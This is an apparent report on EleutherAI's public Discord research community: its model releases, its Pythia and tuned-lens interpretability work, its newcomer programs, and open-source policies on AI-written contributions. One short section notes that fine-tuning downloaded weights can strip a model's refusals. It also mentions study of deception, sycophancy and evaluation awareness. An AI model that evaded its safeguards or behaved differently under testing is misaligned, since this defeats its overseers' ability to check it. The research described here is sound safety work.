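Starting a Discord server is free, so a successful project can easily move to its own. The first to do so began in January 2021, when Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide started using a channel on EleutherAI's server to try to reproduce AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Chemists and biologists joined them. By June the group was large enough to want its own server, which became OpenBioML, a meeting place for open-source AI developers and biologists.

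EleutherAI later lost people as well as projects. In a second retrospective, published in 2023, it named three groups of researchers who had left to found organizations. Leahy and Sid Black, two of EleutherAI's three founders, started Conjecture, which works on alignment. Castricato started CarperAI to study how to train models on human preferences. Tanishq Abraham's MedARC applies AI to medicine. These organizations were not always clearly separate from EleutherAI. In 2022, Phang and colleagues had described CarperAI as a laboratory within EleutherAI.

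The retrospective counts these as successes, but EleutherAI also lost some of its most experienced people to them, at a time when many other core members were taking jobs elsewhere. The announcement of GPT-NeoX-20B had jokingly excused its remaining bugs with the words "we do this in our free time". A year later, EleutherAI wrote that the biggest obstacle to its work was that doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour job was "unsustainable for most contributors".

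It therefore incorporated as a non-profit research institute in early 2023. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit ran it, and Leahy joined the board. More than twenty regular contributors could now do research full-time. The Decoder lists the funders as Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Several funders had an interest in open models, as CoreWeave had shown with GooseAI, but contributors could now receive salaries as well as computer time.

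EleutherAI had trained large models because its members wanted to study them and could not get them any other way. By 2023 other organizations were releasing such models, so EleutherAI's research also shifted toward interpretability, alignment and how models learn. It promised to keep the server open, and Biderman compared the new institute to one "with open doors", where anyone can wander in and listen to a meeting.

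### The server in late 2026

EleutherAI still runs mainly through its public server, where a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators work alongside 15 staff. The staff is down from twenty-odd full-time researchers in 2023, but EleutherAI has now published more than 200 papers, including 28 in the 18 months before incorporation. People have downloaded its models over 100 million times. Its current projects include the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text that avoids the copyright problem of Books3, and safeguards meant to keep working after someone downloads an open-weight model and trains it further.

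The wider community is larger but still modest. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 monthly active members and over 150 community researchers, from more than 30 countries. Only a dozen people volunteer regularly, so many of these researchers presumably come for one project or for the annual Summer of Open AI Research.

EleutherAI's founders had to borrow a channel on Presser's server and TPUs from Google in 2020, but the organization now supports other groups. It has distributed more than $1 million to community projects and provides grants, computing and technical help. As an established non-profit, it also acts as a fiscal sponsor for some groups, receiving and managing their money because they have no legal organization of their own.

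## How were interpretability and alignment projects run in public?

EleutherAI's members wanted large language models partly to study how such models might go wrong. Alignment researchers address this problem by trying to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Interpretability researchers examine what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Many people in both fields fear that a much more capable system could cause a catastrophe. EleutherAI shared that fear, yet it gave away the largest models it could train, and its members discussed how to train bigger ones in channels that anyone could read.

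### Why a worried group released its models

Accounts of EleutherAI's motives differ in emphasis. In a statement to the US Senate, Biderman wrote that the founders thought not releasing models like GPT-3 stifled research on their capabilities, limitations and biases, a concern that doesn't depend on expecting a catastrophe. EleutherAI's anniversary post instead calls safety research a primary motivation from the start, and describes alignment as possibly the most important problem of our lifetime. The post dates from a year after the founding and may reflect hindsight, but there is earlier evidence of an interest in safety. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, which appeared around the beginning of 2021, before the group had released a model, Leahy said that EleutherAI wanted to do "safety-focused research" of its own and to let academics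 study the technology too.

A member called Zermelane described the server as "an unexpectedly terrifying place", where people chatted happily about practical work and then, after a good benchmark result, bantered just as happily about how AGI would take the Earth apart. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Shivanshu Purohit, who later helped run the institute, came to the server because he had no access to GPT-3. He wrote that it led him to focus on AI safety for the first time.

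The main objection to working in public is that it could bring dangerous AI systems sooner. People who do nothing for safety can build on a released model as easily as anyone else. Public training code saves other developers work, and anyone can learn how to scale models by reading a busy channel on the subject. If dangerous systems are ten years away, a release that brings them forward by one year takes away a tenth of the time alignment researchers have left, so it has to make a good deal of useful research possible to be justified.

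EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021) argues that some safety research requires the model itself. Interpretability researchers need to examine a model's internals, but companies that sell access usually show customers only the outputs. Some abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples, become noticeable only in large models. EleutherAI also thought the first truly transformative AI might be little more than a scaled-up language model, so it wanted people to study existing models while they were still fairly harmless. Its evidence that they were harmless was that GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over. It would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

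EleutherAI also argued that more than 99% of the harm from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed that a simple method worked if one spent enough on it. "The only secret was that it was possible," EleutherAI wrote in the post, naming six other large models as evidence that many well-funded groups were acquiring the same capabilities. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause nearly all the damage, and considered it futile to try to keep the technology from them. On machine-written propaganda, it noted that cheap troll farms already existed, and compared language models to Photoshop, which society learned to live with without banning it.

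The argument about research access has held up best. By 2022, Black and colleagues could cite several papers that earlier public models had made possible, including work on how models memorize their training text. The argument that the damage was already done is weaker. The 99% figure is a guess, and EleutherAI itself helped make it true that even volunteers could build such a model, by publishing code that made the next group's job easier. A determined government could certainly train its own model, but poorly funded troublemakers could not, and the public release let them download one.

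Black and colleagues made a narrower case for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B. They accepted that the release might speed up capabilities research, but expected the effect to be small because the laboratories working hardest to advance capabilities already had stronger models. They added that their conclusion "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release".

Those laboratories did learn something from EleutherAI. The code for GPT-J ran the two main operations in each layer side by side instead of one after the other, which made training 15% faster. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trace the technique to GPT-J and list PaLM, a Google model with more than 500 billion parameters, among those that adopted it. The gain may have been different at PaLM's size, and a modest saving in computer time is far from catastrophic. Still, Google copied the technique even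 though its own models were far stronger than EleutherAI's. Because the technique was a training method, withholding the weights alone would not have prevented this. Leahy later acknowledged that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he did not think it was.

### The alignment channels and what came out of them

Critics of the releases could argue with the people responsible for them. EleutherAI ended its defense by inviting critics to #alignment-general, a server channel whose regulars "love to talk about this kind of stuff for hours". Phang and colleagues describe a section of the server for technical alignment discussion, commentary on new papers and reading groups for beginners. One reading group adapted its curriculum from the Cambridge AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Some of these groups met by voice, so the chat history probably preserves less of what their members said.

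None of the other open research groups that Phang and colleagues considered, including the image-dataset group LAION and BigScience, paid much attention to technical alignment. EleutherAI's server is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers on Discord generally discussed.

Much of EleutherAI's writing on alignment grew out of these conversations. Gao, Biderman, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds wrote a blog post on factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into smaller ones. Gao, Leahy, Reynolds and McDonell also worked on the alignment part of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. That part suggests using a language model's knowledge of human values to help train other systems, and getting a model to write out its reasoning so that people can check it. It warns that the written reasoning may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. It also proposes using models to automate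 parts of alignment research, while acknowledging that this could speed up capabilities too.

The anniversary post presents *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (leogao, 2021) as EleutherAI's first contribution to the wider alignment community. In the essay, published on June 2, 2021, Leo Gao set out what members had learned from training models. Gao explained that a lot of their intuitions about scaling remained "siloed in our minds" and might be new to other alignment researchers. Anyone could join the server, but many of the people who could have used its conversations weren't reading them.

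Gao begins with what a model would need to predict text perfectly. With a narrow collection, such as encyclopedia articles, the simplest way to predict the next word is to learn which words tend to go together. Adding social media posts, other languages and pictures makes the number of surface patterns grow very quickly, while the people and objects behind them stay much the same. At some point, representing those people and objects should become simpler for the model than learning every pattern separately.

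He then turns to scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls along a predictable curve as developers use more computing power. If the curve continued forever, it would reach zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict every word people write. So the improvement has to stop somewhere. It might stop early, leaving models that write fluently but reason badly, or it might continue until a model has learned nearly everything text can teach it.

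Gao found the second possibility frightening because training rewards correct grammar and the names of obscure towns long before it rewards sound logic. A model might therefore spend years improving at trivia, run out of easy gains, and then get much better at reasoning with "very little warning". As one response, he considered finding a representation of human values inside a large model and using it to guide a safer system. He gave this about a 10% chance of working.

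Gao presented all this as personal intuition that experiments would probably overturn within a year. In the essay, he thanks seven people for discussion and feedback, but does not say which parts began in which channel. Publishing it gave the argument a title, a date and a permanent web address, and let readers object to particular paragraphs. It drew 11 comments. Gao also considered whether writing publicly about scaling was dangerous and, much as EleutherAI had in defending its releases, answered that the GPT-3 paper had already revealed the secret.

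### Pythia, a set of models for studying how models learn

Most models are published only in their final form, so researchers can test what a model has learned, but not when it learned it or from which documents. Biderman and colleagues built Pythia so that researchers could answer those questions. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, then trained a second set of the same sizes on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. All eight models in each set trained on the same text in the same order.

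A full training run took 143,000 steps, each covering 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, for a total of roughly 300 billion tokens at about 2.1 million per step. The group saved each model before training, after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and after every thousandth step, producing 154 checkpoints per model and 2,464 altogether. No other family of public models in their comparison had more than 30 checkpoints for every model. The group also published a tool that reconstructs the exact text a model saw at each step.

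One experiment tested whether a model repeats recent training passages word for word more often than old ones. Several of the researchers suspected it would, because they pictured a model as gradually absorbing each passage into its general knowledge, and it would have had less time to absorb the recent ones. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorized passages in each batch of 512, in the order the model had seen them.

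If the timing makes no difference, memorized passages should turn up at a constant average rate, and the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for events that occur independently at a steady rate:

P(n) = λⁿe^(−λ) / n!

Here P(n) is the share of batches containing n memorized passages, and λ is the average number per batch. If the average were two, about 14% of batches would contain none. If the rate rose or fell during training, the counts would vary more than the formula allows. The formula fit the 12-billion-parameter models extremely well, so the hunch was wrong. Developers cannot prevent a model from memorizing private text by placing that text early or late in training. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting it at the beginning anyway, so that developers can check for memorization before the run ends.

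In another experiment, the researchers took four of the models back to a checkpoint 7% before the end of training and repeated the rest on the same text, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They then tested which pronouns the models matched with various occupations. All four models made fewer stereotyped choices than before, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, moved from favoring the stereotype to favoring its opposite. Because everything else stayed the same, the pronouns must have caused the change. Scores on a second test of bias also fell, but they fluctuated so much during training that the researchers questioned the test's reliability.

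They also looked at when a model's accuracy on a subject begins to depend on how often that subject appears in its training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, this relationship emerged after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent in smaller models, which rarely answered correctly.

Pythia had 13 authors, whose affiliations included Yale, Cambridge, the University of Amsterdam and an institute in Delhi. Biderman conceived and led the project, and Hailey Schoelkopf trained the models. Others had smaller roles; Mohammad Aflah Khan, for example, helped set up one of the bias tests. The contribution statement lists these roles but doesn't explain how anyone joined. The paper thanks "various members of the EleutherAI Discord Server" for feedback but doesn't specify what they suggested or whether it changed anything.

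The group's public work is easier to see outside the chat. The group released a preliminary set of models before the work was finished, then decided to retrain them all. Three of the original eight sizes had used larger batches than the rest, and the two largest models had followed a slightly different learning-rate schedule. Before the second round, Vincent Hellendoorn, who was not an author, contributed code for a faster way of computing attention, the operation by which a model relates words to one another. This saved the group a lot of time, and because the contribution was code, his name and its purpose are on record.

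Early release meant that other researchers who had run experiments on the preliminary models now had results from a superseded version. Biderman and colleagues repeated all their own experiments on the new models and described the changes in an appendix.

### The tuned lens, a way to read half-finished predictions

Pythia's checkpoints let researchers compare a model at different stages of training. The tuned lens follows a single prediction through a finished model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer revises a long list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies that final conversion after each layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

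The logit lens works well on some models and badly on others. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In their example from the 32-layer, 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, its output was unintelligible before layer 21, probably because earlier layers hold useful information in a different arrangement from the one the final conversion requires.

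The tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer. If h is the hidden state after a given layer, the two methods are

Logit lens: softmax(W · norm(h))

Tuned lens: softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

The model supplies norm, which rescales the numbers, and W, which turns them into a score for each token. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers leave the model unchanged. For each layer, they train only a table of numbers, A, and a list of numbers, b, to bring the early prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

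On the same GPT-Neo example, the tuned lens gave readable predictions where the logit lens had failed. Its predictions also had substantially lower perplexity, meaning that they gave the actual text higher probability. Because a trained translator might work out the answer itself instead of revealing what the model had already computed, Belrose and colleagues checked which features of the hidden state most affected the lens. They found that these features also affected the model's own output. This makes the problem less likely, though a feature can matter to both without the lens showing everything that a layer is doing.

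The project is a fair example of what EleutherAI had promised when it defended its releases. Both lenses require access to a model's hidden states, which researchers had for GPT-Neo because the group had put the model online. It is less certain how much of the work took place in public channels. In 2022, Phang and colleagues listed interpretability among EleutherAI's research topics and noted that the work was still unpublished. Under the public-by-default rule, members could therefore presumably have followed some of it before any paper came out.

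The Pythia and tuned lens projects were connected in several ways. Biderman was an author of both papers, and the Pythia paper thanks Nora Belrose for feedback. Pythia uses separate tables to turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens because this makes interpretability easier, and its paper cites the tuned lens paper, published only a month earlier, to explain the choice. The Pythia group may well have heard about this before the tuned lens paper appeared, but it could have been in an open channel, a private message or a call.

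### Safety after the weights are public

In its 2021 defense, EleutherAI offered little on how to deal with people who misuse a downloaded model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a user or fix a fault. Once people have the weights, the developer can't take them back, and anyone with enough computing power can train the model further (fine-tune it) until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

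EleutherAI now works on safeguards against such fine-tuning and runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, an AI safety organization. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text, so safeguards added then are already in the model when people download it. Other projects study deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it).

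If members discuss a safeguard's weaknesses on the public server, people who want to defeat it can read the discussion too. Phang and colleagues conceded in 2022 that they could scrutinize a major release but not everything people discussed.

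## Can anyone join in, and what happens to newcomers?

Anyone can join EleutherAI's Discord server and start reading, but moving from reading to doing research is harder. In 2022, Phang and colleagues reported that people with minimal computer science backgrounds and no research experience had become core contributors, or even led projects, "within a matter of weeks". EleutherAI now asks people who have come to learn about AI research to mostly observe.

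### Why EleutherAI asks learners to watch

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Phang and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal, and did not count how many newcomers rose so quickly or how many tried. They also described most early members as software engineers, machine learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields, so people without credentials often had skills that a project could use immediately. Wes Brown, for example, found EleutherAI's GPT-Neo model while looking for AI storytelling programs. He already knew high-performance computing and networking, and ended up helping with the cluster that trained GPT-NeoX-20B. His account appears in EleutherAI's second retrospective, which has no testimonials from people who joined and got nowhere. Hailey Schoelkopf, who trained the Pythia models, writes there that she got her chance by being in "just the right place at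 just the right time".

Even in the early days, beginners had trouble finding something to do. EleutherAI's *Get Involved* page, written while members were still building GPT-NeoX, welcomed people of all experience levels and sorted the work by skill. Someone who could write deep learning code had a long list of channels to try, and the group also wanted mathematicians and linguists. The group had little for people new to deep learning, because "we have many more beginners than beginner-friendly tasks".

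The shortage probably got worse as the server became better known. In 2020 nearly everyone there was new to training large models, so beginners often asked questions that everyone else had too. By 2025, members were noticing an influx of volunteers who had often never done research, and the server had no procedure for turning them into contributors. The regulars also had more to lose. According to the second retrospective, people came to the server because they could talk to researchers doing advanced work, and the researchers came to talk to one another. If basic questions filled the channels, the researchers would have less reason to stay, and beginners would lose the chance to talk to them.

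According to EleutherAI's current *Eleuther FAQ*, beginners are welcome to lurk, but for basic instruction a channel of links directs them to friendlier servers, such as those of fast.ai and LearnAITogether. The FAQ advises newcomers, once they feel ready, to read the rules, work out who is doing what, and then introduce themselves or send a project's leader a private message. A newcomer's first contact with a project may well be private, even though the server is public by default.

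Lurking is a slow way to learn how a group works, because a busy server produces more messages than most people can read. In *policy proposal*, a chat discussion among contributors to the mathematics library mathlib, Rothgang (2025) called reading all the old messages "too high a bar" for new contributors.

Groups can also overestimate how closely outsiders are watching. In late 2021 EleutherAI left the live charts of GPT-NeoX-20B's training run on a public web page, without announcing them, to see who would notice. The first person to notice was apparently an anonymous user of the forum 4chan, and other users there ignored the discovery for more than a week.

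A server can instead give beginners a place of their own. Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, lists BIRDS (Beginners in Research Driven Studies) among the programs in the guide to its Discord community, *This is where all the magic happens*.

### The Summer of Open AI Research

EleutherAI's own program for beginners started in its #off-topic channel. Members were discussing the growth of community-driven research and the inexperienced people arriving on the server, and they decided to organize something like a hackathon. They called it the Summer of Open AI Research, or SOAR, though it has no connection with the company OpenAI. The call for participants, *Summer of Open Science*, set a deadline of July 21, 2025, and the program was to run throughout August.

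The organizers had no budget and little time. They gathered 12 projects from researchers at EleutherAI, Cohere, Apart and other organizations. They expected about 100 applications but received more than 500 in two weeks. After a "somewhat chaotic review process", as EleutherAI put it in a retrospective the following May, they accepted 142 people. Ten of the 12 projects continued past the first week, and 99 participants were still active at the end.

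The organizers accepted at most 28% of applicants (142 of more than 500) and kept 70% of the people they accepted (99 of 142). Participants may have been more persistent than the 70% rate implies, because two of the 12 projects stopped. If the projects were about the same size, those two had about 24 members, equal to more than half of the 43 people who left.

Some participants kept working for months after the program ended. Conference workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to a main conference, accepted at least four papers, on subjects such as audio compression and continuing piano music, and more papers were under review. Other projects produced a Python package and a website. Most of the participants involved had never published before. The four accepted papers have 27 authors, so even if none of them was a mentor, fewer than a fifth of the 142 participants were named on one.

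These are respectable results for an unpaid month online, but they cannot show that SOAR turned people into researchers. The organizers picked the applicants who seemed most able to contribute, and those people might have gone into research anyway. One participant, Charles R. W., went on to MATS, a selective AI safety fellowship, and believes that without SOAR he would have looked like a "physicist bandwagoning to AI". He may be right, but he also had a strong background in mathematics. There was no comparison group, although the organizers had enough applicants to create one by choosing randomly among equally qualified people and asking everyone a year later what they were doing.

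The organizers are also reporting on their own program. They don't define "active", which could mean anything from running experiments to posting an occasional message, and they report satisfaction only for participants who reached the end.

### Why volunteers drift away

Losing 30% of participants in a month is not unusual for unpaid work, and EleutherAI called its retention rate surprisingly decent. The server was losing volunteers long before SOAR, as their enthusiasm faded and their work arrived late or not at all.

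Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Stella Biderman developed the idea for the tuned lens, a method for reading a model's half-finished predictions, early in 2022. The project stalled after Ostrovsky started a company and the others were busy. EleutherAI's open server helped bring in Nora Belrose, who became involved after a friend told her about research in one of its channels. She eventually picked up the project and turned it into several new ones.

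Later in 2022, Ben Wang and Leo Gao joined OpenAI, and Stability AI hired most of the people who had experience with image generation. Those who remained spent more of their time on projects organized elsewhere. With less happening on the server, others had a reason to leave too, and members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

Connor Leahy found that people won't do boring work they dislike unless someone pays them, and Biderman reached a similar conclusion. The EleutherAI retrospective explains that the group was preparing its members for extremely well-paid jobs while expecting them to work for free. A community that trains newcomers well will therefore lose many of them, probably the best ones first.

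Biderman's first remedy was to give people something to join. She opened a channel for Pythia, persuaded Katherine Crowson and Aran Komatsuzaki to run projects on the server as well, and helped contributors find money to work for EleutherAI part-time. The group added full-time posts when it incorporated in 2023. Biderman told The NonProfit Times that EleutherAI could carry out longer projects with employees than with only volunteers. Activity recovered, and nearly a dozen people were soon writing interpretability papers. Their channel became so crowded that the organizers set up a new section of the server. But the money and the new projects arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Salaries also do little for the typical newcomer, since EleutherAI has few paid posts.

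EleutherAI has tried giving newcomers smaller tasks and closer supervision. Its 2026 program, described in *Summer of Open AI Research*, lasted five weeks and again took place on Discord. The 16 projects had room for 26 to 71 people in total, or at most four or five per project on average, compared with about twelve in 2025. Each project had named mentors and a list of tasks and expected results, and most had a stated time commitment, ranging from 6 to 30 hours a week.

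One project, for example, had room for one or two people and required at least 15 hours a week. Participants would train several copies of an interpretability tool called a sparse autoencoder on a small Pythia model, starting each copy from different random numbers, and measure how many features the copies had in common. They would then write a blog post, and try other models if time allowed. If someone abandons a project this small, another person can see what remains to be done.

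SOAR accepts people who have never done research and promises them credit for their work, but nearly all the projects require Python. The organizers expected to keep a smaller share of participants in 2026 than in 2025. The 2026 program has produced three workshop papers so far, two of them about astronomy. One of these has 14 authors, although its project advertised only one or two places, so a list of papers is a poor guide to how much the newcomers did.

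### Machine-written contributions

A newcomer who can't yet program can now ask an AI model to write the code, and some projects encourage this. One 2026 SOAR project wanted participants who were comfortable using AI coding assistants and could do high-quality work with them. Maintainers of other projects have become wary because they often receive code that the sender doesn't understand.

Gingerich (2026), in *Eternal November*, compares the new influx of people to an earlier one on Usenet, the largest collection of discussion groups on the early internet. Every September, new students arrived who did not know Usenet's customs. In 1993 so many people joined that the September rush never really ended, and many early users left. Gingerich, who works at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free and open-source software, dates the new influx to November 2025, when Anthropic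 released Claude Opus 4.5 and AI coding tools became much more useful.

Gingerich agrees with maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) that "AI slop" is at best raw material for a contribution. But Gingerich argues that experienced developers should find out what the people who send it want and teach them to build software that others can maintain, rather than shun them. Usenet's old users eventually adapted, and the newcomers learned a great deal from them. Some of today's newcomers may only want to change a program for their own use, which AI has made easier, and they don't need to join a project.

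The comparison is weakest on effort. A student on Usenet in 1993 had to write every clumsy post, and an experienced user could read it in less time than it took to write. With AI, reading often takes longer than writing. Linebender, a group of open-source graphics projects, says in its policy that machine-written changes take little effort to create but a lot to review, because their mistakes are hard to find. The changes also look like careful human work, so reviewers feel pressure to give more feedback than the sender's effort deserves.

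The contribution guide for mathlib warns that a change from somebody unwilling to learn can create more work for the maintainers than it saves. It also says that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of the library's standards. Newer models may do better, but somebody still has to check their code. In *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions*, a discussion on a forum for scientific Python software, one participant doubted that the people submitting AI-assisted contributions were malicious but called the resulting spam "effectively abusive" to maintainers.

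Projects have responded with very different rules. The strictest are in Zig's *Code of Conduct*, which covers the programming language's IRC channel and Zulip chat as well as its code. People may not use language models to write, edit, translate, brainstorm or look for bugs, and they may not talk about chatbots. Those who don't know English can post in their own language and leave readers to translate. Five teams working on another programming language, Rust, adopted a policy for its main code repository in August 2026. It covers using AI to find problems as well as to write code, but Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, stresses that it is not the project's official position on language models.

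A committee convened by the Software Freedom Conservancy in November 2025 concluded that bans alone were no longer a good strategy. In June 2026 the organization published *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations*, policy recommendations for people who use AI when contributing to open-source software.

Some communities restrict AI-generated messages more strictly than AI-generated code. Palaeoverse's *AI policy* allows contributors to the group's research software to submit AI-generated code if they identify it, review it and run the tests, but the group forbids AI-generated messages on its Zulip chat. In the *Discourse LLM Policy* for NixOS, a version of Linux, the forum's moderators justify a similar rule by arguing that anyone who wants a chatbot's opinion can ask a chatbot, whereas "help, feedback, and attention from humans is a more precious commodity". They make exceptions for quotations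 and translations if the writer names the tool, and ask people who post a translation to include the original text.

Most of this evidence comes from software projects and forums, and research servers may have different problems. EleutherAI's FAQ refers newcomers to the rules on its server and does not mention machine-written messages. On a forum for people learning about AI, a notice titled *Prohibited* warns members that moderators will remove unedited AI output that doesn't invite technical discussion.

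Many of these rules depend on people admitting that they used AI. Rothgang proposed mandatory disclosure for mathlib in September 2025, on the grounds that people and AI make different kinds of mistakes and a reviewer needs to know which to look for. Another contributor, Niels Voss, worried that if reviewers held AI use against a contribution, people would lie about it. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa objected that reviewers should judge the quality of the work and ban anyone who floods the project with bad code. The contributors were still revising a draft in January 2026.

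Moderators of the EA Forum (2026), where people discuss effective altruism, tried having writers disclose their AI use and were disappointed with the results. Some writers disclosed it when they did not need to, while others posted text that AI had plainly generated and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 the moderators decided to try labeling posts automatically with Pangram, a detection program they had found "remarkably accurate". On the NixOS forum, one member complained that opponents of AI were searching projects for traces of it and taking over the discussions.

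Another approach is to set stricter rules for newcomers. The maintainers of mypy, a tool for checking Python code, are neutral about AI in general but close new contributors' submissions if they are mostly AI-generated, because they want people who will stay and come to understand the code. *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, a forum discussion about a widely used scientific library, quotes mypy's rule and considers barring first-time contributors from using AI to write code at all. An AI model can often complete a small task faster than a beginner can, but maintainers who give beginners such tasks are usually also hoping to train them for larger ones.

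## Why do some research servers keep part of their work private?

A community with too many unprepared volunteers can write stricter rules or move its work to a place where they cannot post. *On open science research labs on discord and getting more*, a participant's survey of research groups on Discord, describes people with crank theories who arrive looking for approval, usually because a chatbot sent them. Moderators ban them. In the writer's experience, making a server more accessible attracts more cranks and beginners than experts, and the experts leave if the beginners are very active. The writer is therefore rather glad that people still find most of these groups by word of mouth.

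EleutherAI accepted the crowd that an open server attracts. In 2022, Phang and colleagues wrote that it was, to their knowledge, the only major research lab in the world that worked primarily in public, and compared it with three other groups in an appendix.

### What EleutherAI's members wrote about other groups, and how those groups describe themselves

According to the appendix, BigScience worked in an invitation-only Slack workspace. LAION, which builds public datasets of images with captions, had a public Discord server but used private threads extensively. It had a second, entirely private server where members did a lot of their research before it was ready for the public. ML Collective mostly connected researchers with one another, so Phang and colleagues considered it more of a hub than a laboratory.

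This account comes only from members of EleutherAI, who were defending a claim that EleutherAI was unique, though they wrote that they did not mean to dismiss the other groups. They had some inside knowledge of BigScience, since EleutherAI lists a BigScience-led paper among its members' publications. Their point about ML Collective has little to do with privacy, because a hub can be as public as a laboratory.

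BigScience's organizers describe a more open project. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) confirm in *BigScience* that most discussion took place on the company Slack of Hugging Face, which hosted the project. Participants joined as guests and saw only the channels of their own working groups. But the groups kept their working documents in a shared online folder that anyone could read by default, and they made many technical decisions on GitHub. Phang and colleagues mention neither. Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023) describe BigScience in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* as open to "any interested participant". Both descriptions can be true if anyone could ask to join but couldn't see the Slack discussions beforehand.

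More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to its releases from 365 of them. The organized work ended with a workshop in May 2022, and the BLOOM model followed in July. A successor, BigCode, trained models to write computer code and was more selective about its members. Participants needed a professional research background and time to commit, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). By May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants and 48 Slack channels, three of them for its steering committee. The channels were closed to outsiders, who could still follow the training of BigCode's first models on public charts.

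LAION's members told Falling Walls, a German science foundation, about an "open discord community" of over 25,000 people that had grown out of their efforts to collect data. They did not mention a private server. LAION is still active as a non-profit association with a core team of 21, and it describes its contributors as "collaborating in the open". It also works with established institutions. *LAION Big Video Dataset*, by Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, presents a collection of 10 million hours of video, released in August 2026. Five of its twelve authors list LAION as an affiliation, and most of the others work at German universities and research institutes. It is unclear whether LAION still has the second server.

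ML Collective's members have been ambivalent about the word "laboratory". Its co-founder calls it a research lab in an interview with Weights & Biases, *Rosanne Liu Conducting Fundamental ML Research as a Nonprofit*, but also compares it to a co-working space. In *The ML Collective Open Collaboration Social @ ICLR 2024*, Liu, Entezari and colleagues (2024) put "lab" in quotation marks and list it beside a Discord server of more than 6,000 people, an email group and a paper reading group. They wanted to reach anyone who needed a laboratory, including people who had one but did not feel supported there. The reading group was still meeting in August 2025, when ML Collective (2025) publicly posted the video-call link shortly before each session.

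### Where newer communities draw the line

Four communities active in 2025 and 2026 have made different choices. Cohere Labs runs its Discord community with support from company staff. GPU MODE brings together programmers who write fast GPU code and holds competitions for them. Nous Research, which develops open models, has a public web forum. Marin is an "open lab" that trains foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many purposes.

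| | Who can read the discussion | Who can take part | What outsiders can find | What others can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Videos, papers and event listings | Aya, a multilingual dataset and model |
| GPU MODE | Anyone who uses the public Discord invitation | Anyone who joins | Competition results and data | Competition entries, after the competition ends |
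| Nous Research's forum | Anyone on the web | Forum users, with no review before posting | Whole discussions, through search engines | Open models |
| Marin | Anyone | Anyone | A public page for each experiment | Model weights, code and data recipes |

Cohere Labs emails the Discord link only to accepted applicants, but this has not kept the community small. Its *From Showing Up to Leading* reports that more than 1,300 people attended live sessions of a summer school in 2025. Members worked with people outside the community to build Aya, and Cohere Labs' *Community programs* later invited readers to join a separate server for Aya and contribute their own language.

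Entrants in GPU MODE's competitions submit code to a bot in a Discord channel, as GPU MODE's *Using the Discord Bot* explains. They have reason to keep their best ideas private during a competition. *KernelBot*, a paper about the competition platform, reports that the organizers publish every entry afterward under a license that allows reuse. Everyone therefore knows in advance when the secrecy will end.

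Nous Research's forum is easy to find, and the company warns people in its *Community Guidelines* that search engines index their discussions. But eight topics listed there from 2025 had only one reply in total, and the announcement of a new line of models had 46 views. Researchers evidently need a reason to post on a forum, beyond being allowed to read it.

Marin's members use Discord to ask questions and coordinate, but Marin records all its experiments as GitHub issues. Under its contribution rules, contributors should give enough context for someone who has built language models elsewhere to follow. These practices resemble Apache's rule about decisions made in chat. Marin has still achieved good results while working openly. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that Marin's 32-billion-parameter model tied with Ai2's Olmo 3 on win rate in Marin's own tests, although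 a much larger team had trained Olmo 3.

### Reasons for closing a channel

Phang and colleagues describe LAION's private server as a place for work that was not yet ready. An early result may be wrong, and a stranger who sees the plot may repeat it as a finding before the group discovers the bug. Another group may also publish a good idea first. Phang and colleagues nevertheless found that people on EleutherAI's server shared half-supported guesses and failed experiments more freely than researchers usually do. They attributed this partly to Discord's association with games, which kept the tone light. But they were observing people who had chosen to work in public, and researchers who find that inhibiting had probably gone elsewhere.

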